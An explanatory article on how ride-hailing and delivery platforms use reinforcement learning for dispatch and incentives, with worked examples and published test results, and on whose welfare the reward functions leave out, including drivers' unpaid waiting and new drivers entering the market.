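# Reinforcement learning in ride-hailing and delivery marketplaces, and the welfare of drivers, riders and others outside its objective

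## Ride-hailing platforms, learned policies and who is left out of the reward

Ride-hailing platforms such as Uber, Lyft and the Chinese company DiDi connect riders with drivers. Delivery platforms such as DoorDash connect restaurants and shops with customers and the couriers who carry the orders. In both businesses, software makes decisions that a human dispatcher or manager once made. It chooses which driver to offer each order, a decision the industry calls dispatch, quotes the rider a fare, sets the driver's pay, and gives coupons to riders and bonuses to drivers. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023), Lyft's account of its matching system, also describes incentives that steer idle drivers towards places short of cars, and treats matching as central to the whole system.

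Some of these decisions now come from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a decision rule, called a policy, by trial and feedback to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward is a number the company picks, such as fares, profit or completed trips.

The policy affects more people than that number covers. Riders pay and wait. Drivers earn money only during trips but also spend time and fuel between them. Restaurants face crowded counters and cooling food when couriers arrive at the wrong time. Some people request a ride and get none, because a platform can reject requests as well as match or delay them. People who never use the app share the roads with the cars.

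### One driver's working day

Engineers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of decisions made in sequence. An MDP consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. A city with thousands of drivers has too many possible combinations of matches to model as a single MDP, so Azagirre and colleagues built theirs around one driver and assumed that every driver follows the same model.

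A hypothetical driver is waiting outside a railway station at eight in the morning. Her state is her location, the time and local conditions such as the number of nearby requests and free cars. The possible actions are to serve a particular request or stay idle for a while. In Lyft's version, the reward is her earnings from the trip, or zero if she stays idle. After a trip, her next state is the destination and her arrival time. The model describes her day, but the software selects the actions. She can decline an offer, but she does not choose from the full list of requests.

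Suppose two requests are open. One pays her £18 and ends in a quiet suburb, and the other pays £12 and ends in the city centre. A rule that looked only at the current trip would choose £18. An RL policy also uses a value function, the expected future reward from a given state:

$V(s) = E[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s]$

Here $s$ is the current state, each $r$ is a reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. For simplicity, this example sets $\gamma$ to 1. If a driver who reaches the suburb mid-morning can expect another £70 that day, and one who reaches the centre can expect £85, the suburban trip is worth £88 and the central one £97, so the policy sends her to the centre.

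Those estimates come from experience. After each step the program compares what it predicted with what followed, and moves the old estimate part of the way:

$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$

The new state is $s'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose another driver does go to the suburb and waits 50 minutes without an order, by which time the estimate for the rest of the day is £60. The reward was zero, so this trip suggests a value of £60 instead of the £70 the program had predicted. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the estimate for the suburb drops to £69. After many such mornings, the policy treats the suburb as a poor place to end a trip.

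A driver still has to take the rider there. The value function helps the platform place its fleet well, but that doesn't necessarily give each driver the best available day.

### Dividing the gain from a trip

Surplus is what a party gains from a trade. The rider's surplus is the value of the trip minus the fare, the driver's is pay minus cost, and the platform's is the fare minus the driver's pay, before the platform's other costs. Suppose a rider values a trip at £20 and providing it costs the driver £10, including fuel, wear and time. The table compares two ways of pricing the trip.

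| | Fare £15, pay £12 | Fare £18, pay £11 |
|---|---|---|
| Rider's surplus | £5 | £2 |
| Driver's surplus | £2 | £1 |
| Platform's surplus | £3 | £7 |
| Total | £10 | £10 |

The totals match because the fare and the pay cancel out. Write $v$ for the rider's value, $c$ for the driver's cost, $p$ for the fare and $w$ for the pay:

$(v - p) + (w - c) + (p - w) = v - c$

As long as the trip goes ahead, prices only affect how the £10 is divided. A policy trained to maximise profit will still choose the second column, where the platform's take rate (the share of the fare it keeps) rises from 20% to about 39%, even though the trip itself is no better. A policy trained to maximise fares would make the same choice, while one trained to maximise driver earnings would choose the first column. For a policy trained to maximise completed trips, the two columns would be equivalent.

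A higher fare can also shrink the total surplus. If a second rider values an identical trip at £16, both riders travel at a fare of £15, the platform makes £6, and the two trips together create £16 of surplus. At £18 the second rider stays at home, the platform makes £7 from one trip, and the total surplus is £10. The higher fare is still more profitable because the platform loses only its own £3 from the second trip, not the £3 that the second rider and the driver would have shared.

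### Absent, present by proxy, or protected by the platform's own limit

The reward can leave out a person's interests altogether. In Lyft's published model the reward is driver earnings, so it omits the rider's surplus and the driver's costs, and an idle hour scores zero. Uber's engineering article *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a system that also gives zero reward for idling, so that its model learns which destinations leave drivers stranded. Waiting therefore counts as lost future reward, but not as a burden on the driver who waits. A sum of earnings is also the same whether two drivers make £100 each in a day or one makes £180 and the other £20. Neither company's published reward includes a term for people outside the market, who bear the traffic.

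More often an interest enters the reward through a proxy, a stand-in that the platform can measure. DiDi's matching system in Brazil, described in *EXHOLD* (Liu, Wan and Lu, 2026), is an example. It briefly holds back some driver-order pairs in case a better match appears. It learns with a contextual bandit, a simpler relative of full RL that learns from the outcome of each choice without planning a sequence of them. A completed trip scores +1. Cancellations are penalized, more heavily when the passenger cancels than when the driver does. Liu and colleagues say this is because bad passenger experiences are harder to model from past data, and they set the weights partly by "business impact considerations". A further term for waiting and pickup time is deliberately small. A passenger who waits a long time without cancelling therefore lowers the reward only slightly, and a trip that the driver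 completes at a loss still scores +1.

DiDi has since replaced the hand-written reward with a learned one. *ALIGN-HOLD* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on pairs of past interactions that shared an order, a driver or a local market at about the same time, where one ended in a completed trip and the other did not. The model learns to score the completed one higher, and its score becomes the reward. In a 28-day randomized test in five Brazilian cities, covering about 100,000 requests a day, trip completion rose by 0.57% and driver income by 0.64% compared with the older system. But the reward is still a proxy based on completion, and in two simplified variants that learned from the same kind of signal, completion rose slightly while driver income fell slightly. Without a filter that discards ambiguous feedback, completion rose by 0.17% and driver income fell by 0.37%.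 Without extra training on difficult pairs, completion rose by 0.10% and driver income fell by 0.26%.

Merchants' interests can also enter the reward through a proxy. Wu, Hou and Xie (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation*, describe a DoorDash system that learns from delivery speed, courier utilization (roughly, how much of couriers' time goes to deliveries) and congestion at merchants. Congestion is reasonable to measure, but it is only an indirect measure of a restaurant's profit or its standing with customers.

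In other cases the only protection is a limit that the platform sets for itself. EXHOLD must keep the share of would-be completed trips that it holds back unnecessarily below a threshold that DiDi chooses. In *Let's Talk About Lyft Pricing*, Patil (2026), the executive who runs Lyft's marketplace, puts the company's average fee at about 14% of what passengers pay and describes a 30% cap, with any monthly excess going back to the driver. The fee excludes insurance, taxes and government charges, so a rise in those costs can reduce the driver's share of the fare without counting toward the cap. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organization, calculated that Uber and Lyft retain between 43% and 49.5% of each fare. The different treatment of insurance and charges may explain part of the gap between this estimate and Patil's. Self-imposed limits can be useful, but the company that defines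 what they measure also benefits from loosening them.

### What companies have disclosed

Dispatch affects which trips take place and who drives them, but it does not by itself change the fare or the pay for a given trip. The division of surplus in the table depends on fares and pay, so it matters a good deal whether RL sets these or only dispatches drivers.

The use of RL in dispatch is well documented. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022), by DiDi engineers, describes an RL dispatcher in large-scale use on a platform that makes tens of millions of matches a day. Lyft rolled out its version globally in 2021. Uber reports using a learned value function for matching in more than 400 cities. DoorDash's policy adjusts an existing optimizer instead of choosing matches directly. For each store, it picks a multiplier that shifts the optimizer between delivery quality and batching, in which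 one courier carries several orders.

As of December 2026, there is no known public account of a ride-hailing or delivery platform using a full RL policy in live service to set the base fare or the driver's pay for each trip, though several disclosures come close.

*The Incentives Platform at Lyft* (2022) describes software that predicts how individual riders and drivers will respond to a coupon or bonus, then decides who gets one. The software uses bandit methods to balance trying new options against repeating successful ones. These incentives change what some people pay and earn, but not the underlying fare. Lucht's *How Netflix, Lyft, and Yahoo use Contextual Bandits for Personalization* (2024) reports that Lyft also uses bandits to tune certain parameters inside its core pricing algorithms. If so, learning from feedback already affects Lyft's live fares, as an adjustment within a larger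 system. But this is a second-hand account on the blog of a company that sells bandit software, and Patil's later description of Lyft's fares lists their inputs without naming any learning method.

The nearest case on the pay side comes from trucking. Uber Freight finds truck drivers for loads that it has promised to move. In *Reimagining Uber Freight’s carrier pricing algorithm to drive better outcomes*, Chong, Ro and colleagues explain how it sets the price it offers them, hour by hour, until someone books. They model the problem as an MDP that minimizes the expected cost of covering the load. The system is related to RL but is not an example of it, because it calculates prices from predicted booking probabilities and the costs of similar past loads instead of learning a policy by trial and error. The cost it minimizes is the truckers' revenue, so the objective does include the workers'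 interest, but as something to reduce. Testing included a switchback experiment, which alternates two algorithms over successive periods, and the total cost of covering loads fell. Chong and colleagues attribute the saving to smoother prices and earlier bookings. Earlier notice may suit truckers too, but the reported measure does not include their costs.

Uber's disclosures about passenger fares are less specific. Its job advertisement *Staff Optimization Engineer, Dynamic Pricing* describes a team that forecasts demand, makes machine-learning predictions and solves network optimization problems to reach a pricing decision for each rider session. RL may or may not be part of that process. The biography beneath Uber's account of RL in matching places one of the engineers behind the work in the company's "Matching and Driver Pricing organization". This suggests that Uber has RL expertise close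 to decisions about driver pay, but does not show that RL makes those decisions.

Outside tests also cannot show whether a learned policy sets prices. Consumer Reports checked ten trips on one airport route in Portland, Oregon, at similar times and got eight different prices. Patil explains such results by saying that prices can change within two minutes and that Lyft's algorithm treats many people checking one route at once as a surge in demand. Both the spread and the explanation are equally consistent with a learned policy and with a fixed formula fed by changing data.

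Researchers have built RL systems for these decisions. *Dynamic multi-agent deep reinforcement learning-based pricing and incentivization approach* (2026) has an agent adjust ride fares to maximize profit, in a model whose drivers always comply with the platform. *Order Acquisition Under Competitive Pressure* (2025) trains a policy for ride-hailing subsidies and reports results from a simulator. RL can also set live prices, at least for ordinary goods. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes field experiments that began in July 2018 on Alibaba's shopping site Tmall, in which deep RL set the real prices of thousands of products. The lack of a published ride-hailing equivalent is therefore weak evidence that none exists, since companies have commercial reasons to describe their matching but not their pricing.

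The objective behind live fares and pay remains unknown, as does the weight it gives to a driver's likelihood of accepting a low offer. It is also unknown whether the system learns from each rider's or driver's past responses. Whatever method sets fares and pay also affects where the dispatch policy learns to send drivers, because DiDi's value function learns from trip fares and Lyft's from driver earnings.

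## How learned dispatch works and what it changed for drivers, riders and merchants

The simplest way to dispatch a car is to send the nearest free one. This works well while cars are plentiful. When they are scarce, the nearest car may be far away. Its driver then spends longer reaching the rider, which leaves fewer cars free and makes the next pickup take longer still. Azagirre and colleagues describe this spiral, which researchers call the wild goose chase, and trace Lyft's RL project to the pandemic, when drivers stayed scarce for long periods. Value-based dispatch is meant to prevent such shortages by taking into account where each trip will leave the driver.

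### One dispatch cycle

Each dispatch cycle starts with the value of every free driver's state. Lyft calculates this value by averaging later earnings over drivers, including those who take fewer trips or log off early. If one driver who logs on in Oakland at 7 am goes on to make $300 and another makes $150, the value of Oakland at 7 am is $225. Lyft builds each value from overlapping zones, time slots and vehicle types, so the estimate for a street with few trips also uses data from nearby streets. Azagirre and colleagues rejected deep neural networks as too opaque for such a critical system. Uber uses one and retrains it every week. DiDi's dispatcher keeps a table with one number per location and updates it frequently to reflect changes over the day.

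The software then scores every feasible pairing of a driver with a request. Lyft's score is the advantage, the extra money a driver can expect from taking the trip instead of staying put:

$\Delta(s,a) = r + (1-q)\,(\gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s))$

Here $q$ is the chance of a cancellation and $d$ is the length of the trip. As before, $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ are the values of the driver's starting and ending states. The bracketed term is what she gains or loses by moving. A cancelled trip leaves her where she was, so the formula multiplies this term by the chance that the trip goes ahead.

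Suppose a rider requests a trip from the edge of a theatre district. Driver A is two minutes away, outside the theatres, where her state is worth £90. Driver B is four minutes away across the river, where requests are rare and his state is worth £70. (Such a gap is realistic. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, a paper by DiDi's engineers, reports very different values at places close together.) The trip pays £15 and ends where the value is £80. The chance of a cancellation is 5% for A and 10% for B, because B's pickup takes longer. For simplicity, $\gamma$ is 1.

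- Driver A: $0.95 \times 15 + 0.95 \times (80 - 90) = £4.75$
- Driver B: $0.90 \times 15 + 0.90 \times (80 - 70) = £22.50$

Driver B gets the trip although driver A is nearer, because sending A would take a car away from a place where another request is likely soon and leave B stranded. The rider waits two minutes longer. A would also have been slightly better off taking this trip, but instead she waits for the theatre crowd. If no request comes, no later match makes up for her loss.

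A real city has many requests and free drivers at once, so the software collects them for a few seconds and looks for the set of matches with the highest total score:

$\max \sum_{i,j} \Delta_{ij}\,x_{ij}$

where $x_{ij}$ is 1 if rider $i$ gets driver $j$ and 0 otherwise, and nobody can appear in more than one match. DiDi solves this every two seconds with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems. Batching helps even without learned values. In an example from Azagirre and colleagues, rider 1 is three minutes from one driver and two from another, so a rule that handles riders one by one sends the closer car. A minute later rider 2 appears, five minutes from the car that has just gone and ten from the one that is left. The two pickups take 12 minutes in total, and the opposite assignment would have taken eight.

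DiDi instead scores each pair by putting the fare, the change in the driver's value and a penalty such as pickup distance on a common scale, weighting them, and multiplying the result by the predicted chance that the trip is completed. The weights change during the day. In one large city, tuning in a simulator produced a fare weight that fell from 0.43 to near zero, because values learned early in the day rest on few trips. In another, where riders cancelled more often, the weight on pickup distance rose from 0.22 to 0.55.

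After sending out the matches, the system corrects its values. Lyft uses the temporal-difference update from the previous section's suburban example, with $\gamma^{d}$ in place of $\gamma$ because trips differ in length. For an idle driver, the program records a four-second trip that stays in place and pays nothing, so the value of her location falls a little with every cycle until somebody there gets an order. DiDi's dispatcher updates its values before it knows the outcome, because collecting the result of every assignment in real time proved impractical. It averages over completed and cancelled trips, weighting each by its predicted probability. Errors in that prediction therefore affect the values as well as the matches.

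DoorDash's policy acts one step earlier, resetting each store's multiplier every 20 seconds to one of five values between 0.8 and 1.2. Low values favour batching and high values favour fast delivery. Wu and colleagues trained the policy on logged data. To get enough variety in the logs, they first chose multipliers at random for about two days, in 0.5% of regions at a time. In a second round, they mixed random choices with those of an early version of the policy. The training also penalizes high estimates for choices that the logs do not support, which limits how far the policy can depart from choices DoorDash has already tried on real orders.

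### Why the tests switch whole areas on and off

An ordinary A/B test, which would give the new algorithm to half the riders and compare the two halves, can mislead in a marketplace because both halves share the same drivers. Suppose 12 people request rides, ten drivers are free, and the old algorithm serves five riders in each half. A new algorithm that only moves its own riders to the front of the queue might serve six of them and leave four served in the other half. The test would show a 50% advantage for the new algorithm, even though the total is still ten trips. The test can also understate a benefit. Azagirre and colleagues point out that RL would balance drivers better across the whole city, which affects riders in both halves, so comparing the halves would misjudge the effect.

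A switchback experiment avoids this by using the same algorithm for everyone in an area at any one time. In Azagirre and colleagues' simplified schedule, one algorithm, chosen at random, runs in a region's first hour and the other runs in the second. The order is reversed the following week, so each algorithm runs once in, say, the hour after midnight on Monday. Lyft discards the data from just before and after each switch.

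The weakness of this design is that cars start each window where the previous algorithm left them. At Lyft, most measures took two to three hours to settle after the switch to RL, so measuring its full effect required windows of more than four hours. Longer windows yield fewer observations, since a week holds 168 one-hour windows per region but only 42 four-hour ones.

DiDi's tests alternated between the old and new algorithms every three hours, and DoorDash's every two. If DiDi's markets settle as slowly as Lyft's, much of each window measured the transition from one algorithm to the other. That would normally make a good policy look worse than it is, because the old algorithm starts each window with drivers the new one placed well, while the new one starts with drivers the old one placed badly. DiDi's engineers say that time-switching usually underestimates long-term effects. But a policy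 that collected good fares now and left drivers badly placed afterward would look better than it is, because the resulting losses would be counted in the other algorithm's window. Wu and colleagues monitored such carryover in DoorDash's test.

### Results for drivers, riders and merchants

The table gives the main results of the four companies' tests, each compared with the dispatch system that the company was using before.

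| Test | Drivers or couriers | Riders or customers |
|---|---|---|
| DiDi: five cities, two weeks | Total driver income up 1.342% | Completion rate up 0.422%; rate of driver acceptance up 0.296% |
| Lyft: all its regions, about a month in 2021 | No earnings figure | Requests with no available driver down 13%; rider cancellations down 3%; five-star ratings up 1% |
| Uber: global tests, published in July 2025 | Driver earnings up 0.52% | Rider cancellations down 2.2% |
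| DoorDash: about 4,000 regions, two weeks, published in 2026 | Courier time per delivery down 1.26 seconds; share of orders batched up 0.495 percentage points | No significant change in delivery time or in the share of orders more than 20 minutes late |

DiDi's average gain in driver income depends heavily on its two largest test cities, which supplied 86% of the requests behind it. Income rose by 1.977% and 1.255% in those cities and by 0.279% in a medium-sized one. It fell by 0.739% in a smaller city and rose by 0.145% in the smallest. If each city counted equally, the average gain would be 0.58%. The completion rate fell in both small cities, by about 0.8% and 1.1%. The engineers suspect that a short-sighted rule is already efficient where cars and requests are sparse. DiDi published no margins of error, so the losses may be noise, but a driver in a small city has little reason to expect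 the headline gain.

DiDi's later EXHOLD system, which decides how long to delay a match, produced more even results. In a test in five Brazilian cities, Liu and colleagues found that driver income rose in every city, by 0.37% to 0.63%. The gain was 0.66% at peak times and 0.35% off-peak. The test ran for three weeks over Christmas and New Year, so the results may not apply to the rest of the year.

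Lyft estimates that its drivers gave millions more rides a year. Azagirre and colleagues write of "higher earnings opportunities" but do not report hourly earnings or any other measure of what drivers took home. They do report more than $30 million a year in additional revenue for Lyft. The extra rides probably raised drivers' combined pay, but without data on hours and costs, the typical driver's gain cannot be calculated.

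Uber does report earnings, but it does not specify whether the 0.52% refers to total or hourly earnings, or how many of the more than 400 cities that now use the system took part in the tests. For a driver who makes £150 a day, 0.52% is 78p.

Lyft riders failed to find a driver 13% less often, the largest effect in the table. Azagirre and colleagues say this failure is arguably the worst outcome for a rider. They do not publish the original rate, so the fall could be from 10% of requests to 8.7%, or from 1% to 0.87%. They also credit the system with shorter waits and lower prices, but the table has no figure for either.

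DoorDash's changes were statistically significant but very small. Couriers' active time per delivery fell by about 0.1%, from an average of more than 19 minutes, which saves 350 hours over a million deliveries. The only result that concerns merchants directly is the time couriers spend waiting at the store, which fell by 0.86 seconds from about four and a half minutes. Shorter waits should mean slightly less crowding at the counter, but Wu and colleagues do not report merchants' sales, the state of the food on arrival or couriers' pay. Whether more batching is good for couriers depends on whether the pay for the second order makes up for the extra driving and carrying.

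### What each reward counts

DoorDash's reward is the negative of a weighted average over the deliveries in a region:

$R = -\,\mathrm{average}\,(\alpha\,T_j + \beta\,X_j)$

For delivery $j$, $T_j$ is the time from the customer's order to the drop-off. The courier's excess time, $X_j$, is the time from accepting the order to dropping it off, minus the time the direct drive from store to customer takes. Suppose a customer orders at 11:55, a courier accepts at noon and delivers at 12:25, and the direct drive takes ten minutes. Then $T_j$ is 30 minutes and $X_j$ is 15 minutes, which covers the drive to the store, the wait at the counter and any detour for another order.

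A slow kitchen therefore lowers the reward, but only through the delay it causes. The policy also uses courier waiting time as an input when choosing its multiplier. The reward has no term for the merchant's sales or costs, or for courier pay. If DoorDash halved its pay for batched orders and couriers kept accepting them, the reward would not change. Wu and colleagues set $\alpha$ at 0.9 because this gave a balanced mix of multipliers in offline checks, rather than basing it on an estimate of what a minute is worth to a customer or a courier.

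The EXHOLD test shows how much such weights can matter. With the deployed weights, which penalize passenger cancellations more heavily than driver cancellations, passenger cancellations after a driver had accepted fell by 1.99%. Driver cancellations fell by 0.92%, which was not statistically significant. When DiDi penalized driver cancellations more heavily instead, passenger cancellations fell by 1.20% and driver cancellations by 1.06%. Driver income rose by 0.43%, less than the 0.50% rise under the deployed weights, perhaps because drivers also lose a fare when a passenger cancels.

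Uber's reward is the hardest to assess. Uber describes it in terms of utilization and throughput and gives completed trips a positive score, but does not disclose whether that score is the fare, the driver's pay or something else.

### Fares as a stand-in for earnings

In Lyft's published work, Azagirre and colleagues define the reward as the driver's dollar earnings when they set out their model, but as the trip fare when they explain the advantage and the update. DiDi's researchers also treat earnings and fares as interchangeable. In the five-city test, "total driver income" is proportional to the money value of completed trips. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach*, trained a dispatcher in a simulator to maximize driver income, using the total price of the orders served as the reward.

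Under a fixed commission this substitution is nearly harmless. Let $p_t$ be the fare for a driver's trip at time $t$, $w_t$ the pay, and $k$ a take rate that is the same for every trip, so that $w_t = (1-k)\,p_t$. For any given policy, the value of a state measured in pay is then

$V_w(s) = E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t w_t\right] = (1-k)\,E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t p_t\right] = (1-k)\,V_p(s)$

where $V_p$ is the value measured in fares. Every term in the advantage shrinks by the same factor, so $\Delta_w = (1-k)\,\Delta_p$. The total score of every possible set of matches shrinks by that factor too, and the set that was best before is still the best. The platform's own share, $k\,p_t$, is also proportional to the fare. A policy that maximizes fares therefore maximizes the drivers' combined gross earnings and the platform's commission at the same time. This is a real common interest, although it covers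 neither drivers' costs nor the way trips are shared out among them.

If driver pay departs even slightly from a fixed percentage of the fare, a reward based on fares and one based on driver earnings can rank trips differently. Suppose the platform takes a £2 booking fee from each fare and then 25% of the rest. Three £6 trips bring in £18 in fares and pay the driver £9. One £16 trip brings in less but pays the driver £10.50. If both options take the same time and end in the same place, the reward based on fares favours the three short trips and the reward based on earnings favours the long one.

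The gap can become much wider once a platform sets fares and pay separately, as Uber did when it ended its fixed commission. Take two requests of equal length with the same destination:

| | Fare | Driver's pay | Platform's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | £20 | £11 | £9 |
| Second request | £16 | £13 | £3 |

A policy trained on fares or profit sends the driver to the first request, while one trained on earnings sends her to the second. The difference also builds up in the value function. Values learned from fares will be high wherever riders pay a lot, including districts where the platform keeps most of the money, and the policy will steer drivers there. The choice between Lyft's two definitions therefore matters a good deal.

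A recent test suggests that fares and driver income still move together in some of DiDi's markets. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispatcher that learns from records of completed trips by supervised training, without RL, and whose matching objective includes platform revenue. In a 14-day test in three cities outside China, with the algorithms alternating every hour, the gross value of trips rose by 2.97% and driver income by 2.99%. A stable commission would produce such similar figures, but so would calculating driver income from fares, as DiDi's engineers did in the earlier test.

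### What short tests of averages miss

In the GenMatch test, drivers completed 3.84% more trips but earned 2.99% more, so income per completed trip fell by about 0.8%. The average pickup became 1.84% quicker, which offset some of the extra work. The published results do not include the length of the additional trips, so it is unclear whether drivers earned more after fuel and vehicle wear.

An average can also rise while most people lose. If 100 drivers each earn £100 a day, and a new policy raises ten drivers' earnings by £19 and cuts everyone else's by £1, total income goes up by 1%. Switchbacks are badly suited to detecting this because they randomize periods rather than people. The same driver works under both algorithms on the same day, so her weekly earnings reflect both. A company could still compare how widely hourly earnings vary under each algorithm, but none of the four published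 such a comparison.

Lyft's driver state doesn't include what the driver has earned so far, and neither does DiDi's, which consists only of a location. In the theatre example, the software would treat driver A the same way whether she had already made £150 that evening or nothing. A driver who has repeatedly lost out in such choices gets no priority for the next trip.

Other effects take longer than a few weeks to appear. Better dispatch creates more surplus, and prices determine who gets it. Azagirre and colleagues say that Lyft can pass the savings from quicker pickups on to riders through lower prices or to drivers through higher earnings. Lyft could also keep the savings. A month-long test will miss any later change in fares or pay that the efficiency gain makes possible.

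The policy also changes the data it learns from. Each version of Uber's value function moves drivers to new places, and their trips from there train the next version. Because Uber retrains the function weekly, a two-week test would cover only about two rounds of this feedback. Uber now also uses the function to position autonomous vehicles where it expects demand, so human drivers may face more competition in the places the function rates highly. Tests on human drivers alone would miss this effect.

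To measure the effect of a full rollout, DiDi's engineers studied one large city where the dispatcher launched in late December 2021. They estimated what would have happened there without it, using the city's own history and trends in 36 other cities, and put the improvement at about 5.3%. This figure is not comparable to the income gain in the switchback test because it refers to an undisclosed mixture of performance measures. The engineers also caution that the system had been running for only a short time.

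Even an accurate long-run total of driver income would have to be divided by the hours drivers spend online to show whether they earn more per hour. Within a three-hour test window, few people can change their plans in response to better earnings, so hours barely change and a rise in total income is also a rise in hourly income. Over several months, existing drivers can work longer and new ones can join. If hours online also grew by 1.342%, DiDi's 1.342% gain in total driver income would leave average hourly income unchanged.

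## Unpaid waiting time and the entry of new drivers

Most platforms let drivers log on whenever they like and pay them only for trips. When earnings rise, drivers work longer hours and new drivers join, so more people wait for the same orders. This can undo the gain, whether it came from better dispatch or higher pay per trip.

### Why waiting drivers look free

A rider's wait depends on how far away the nearest free car is. If free cars lie at random across a city, with an average of $\rho$ per square kilometre, the average straight-line distance to the nearest one, in kilometres, is

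$d = \dfrac{1}{2\sqrt{\rho}}$

With four free cars per square kilometre, the nearest is 250 metres from a rider on average, and with 16 it is 125 metres away. Halving the pickup distance therefore takes four times as many waiting drivers. A company that paid drivers by the hour would have to weigh the cost of their wages against the benefit of quicker pickups, whereas a platform that pays only for trips gets that benefit at almost no direct cost.

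Some waiting is useful to everyone. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, point out that it would be a disaster if every driver were always busy, because no car would be free when a rider asked for one. But drivers can spend much of their time unpaid. *Competing Platforms and Transport Equilibrium* reports that drivers in New York City spend almost half their time without a passenger, either idling or on the way to a pickup. Equitable Growth's *New evidence on the success of gig-worker pay standards for ride-hail drivers* puts the share at around 40%.

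A platform's objective can leave out drivers who wait and get no rider, as a recent model of driver bonuses shows. *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) sets the bonus in each zone of a city to maximize the platform's net operating profit, which is the total value of matches to the platform minus the bonuses paid. It uses optimization rather than RL, and its results come from computer experiments. A driver who heads for a bonus zone and gets no rider earns no bonus and adds nothing to this total. Drawing in people who were offline or working for a competitor can raise profit even when the platform already serves every request, because a wider choice of cars allows more valuable matches. The main limit on this is that the platform also has to pay the bonus to drivers who would have found a rider anyway.

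Over a longer period, waiting does hurt the platform, because drivers who wait too long quit and the platform must then raise pay per trip or accept slower pickups. Hall and colleagues understand that Uber's pricing team looked primarily at utilization when it decided on fare changes. But a platform has little reason to reduce waiting if new drivers keep replacing those who leave.

### How entry removes a pay rise

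A driver's hourly earnings before costs, $h$, are her pay per trip, $w$, times the number of trips she completes per hour online, $n$:

$h = w \times n$

Suppose riders in a city take 2,000 trips an hour, each lasting 20 minutes, and the platform raises pay from £10 to £11 a trip. For simplicity, the number of trips stays the same.

| | Before | Just after the rise | After entry |
|---|---|---|---|
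| Pay per trip | £10 | £11 | £11 |
| Drivers online | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Trips per driver per hour | 2 | 2 | 1.82 |
| Hourly earnings | £20 | £22 | £20 |
| Hours of waiting, all drivers | 333 | 333 | 433 |

Each hour, drivers as a group now receive £2,000 more but put in 100 more driver-hours, and all of that extra time is spent waiting. Each newcomer earns £20 an hour, all of it from trips that other drivers would have driven. If newcomers could have earned nearly £20 an hour elsewhere, riders benefit from quicker pickups but hardly anyone else is better off.

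Hall and colleagues looked for this pattern in Uber's records from 36 US cities between June 2014 and January 2017. Uber changed its per-mile and per-minute rates several times in every city, usually lowering them, and not always in the same week as in other cities. At the time, drivers received the fare minus Uber's service fee, so a change in fares changed their pay too. The researchers compared each city's results before and after a change with those of cities whose fares had not changed that week, allowing for lasting differences between cities and for each city's own trend.

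After a 10% fare rise, drivers' hourly earnings were about 6% higher in the first week but only about 1% higher by the eighth. The long-run estimate is a 0.7% gain, with a margin of error that includes zero. Most of the gain disappeared because utilization, the share of online time that drivers spend carrying passengers, fell by about 7%. Surge pricing, which multiplies fares when cars are short, fell by about 2%. Hours spent carrying passengers fell by about 2.5%, which, given the fall in utilization, implies that drivers spent nearly 5% more hours online. This increase came more from existing drivers working longer hours than from a rise in the number of drivers. Riders' waits became about 6% shorter, but this did not make up for the higher price.

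Hall and colleagues infer that drivers benefited from fare rises even though hourly earnings stayed flat, because drivers chose to work more. Waiting also costs drivers less than carrying passengers, because they travel about 30% more slowly without a passenger and can stop altogether. When the researchers subtract an assumed cost of 30 cents a mile, the estimated effect on earnings is again slightly positive, but much less precise.

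Two of the three researchers work for Uber and own shares in it, and the finding that higher fares barely raise hourly earnings suits the company. In *Delivering Higher Pay?*, the university economists An, Garin and Kovak (2025) found a similar pattern in food delivery after Seattle's minimum payment for each delivery took effect in January 2024. They compared 377 regular couriers who had worked mainly in Seattle with 908 who had worked elsewhere in Washington State. The Seattle couriers' average pay per delivery rose by $3.56, from $10.37, even though tips fell. Their monthly earnings rose for one month and then returned to the old level, because they completed about 26% fewer deliveries.

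An and colleagues found no clear compensating fall in couriers' hours online, while waits between deliveries, previously six or seven minutes, grew by about five. Couriers also travelled at least a quarter of a mile further between one drop-off and the next pickup, so part of the extra waiting cost them fuel.

It is less certain that entry caused this. Within three months newcomers were making most of Seattle's deliveries, while in the rest of the state existing couriers made twice as many as newcomers. But the number of deliveries by newcomers changed in almost the same way in both places. Newcomers kept arriving in Seattle at the normal rate while orders were falling, after the apps had added fees of about $5 an order. An and colleagues accept that lost demand alone could explain flat earnings. Some apps also stopped asking for a tip at checkout, and earnings would have risen if tips had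 not fallen.

### What this means for better dispatch

Better dispatch raises trips per hour instead of pay per trip, but $h$ goes up either way and gives people the same reason to drive more. The size of the lasting gain depends on how strongly hours respond. Suppose dispatch raises drivers' total income by a small percentage $g$, and extra drivers then share this income without adding to it. If hours online rise by $\varepsilon$ percent for every 1% rise in hourly earnings, the lasting gain in hourly earnings is roughly

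$\dfrac{g}{1+\varepsilon}$

Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Flexible Work*, estimated $\varepsilon$ at about 1.72 for established Uber drivers in the United States. If DiDi's drivers responded similarly, the 1.342% rise in total income in DiDi's five-city test would become a lasting rise of about 0.5% in hourly earnings. New drivers would reduce that rise further, and completely free entry would reduce it to zero.

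This comparison slightly understates the benefits of better dispatch. Higher fares drive some riders away, but quicker and more reliable pickups attract riders, so better dispatch can create more work. It is therefore plausible that it raises drivers' combined income, even in the long run. Showing that a typical driver earns more per hour would require evidence from well beyond the eight weeks that Uber's markets took to adjust, and the tests at DiDi and Lyft did not run that long.

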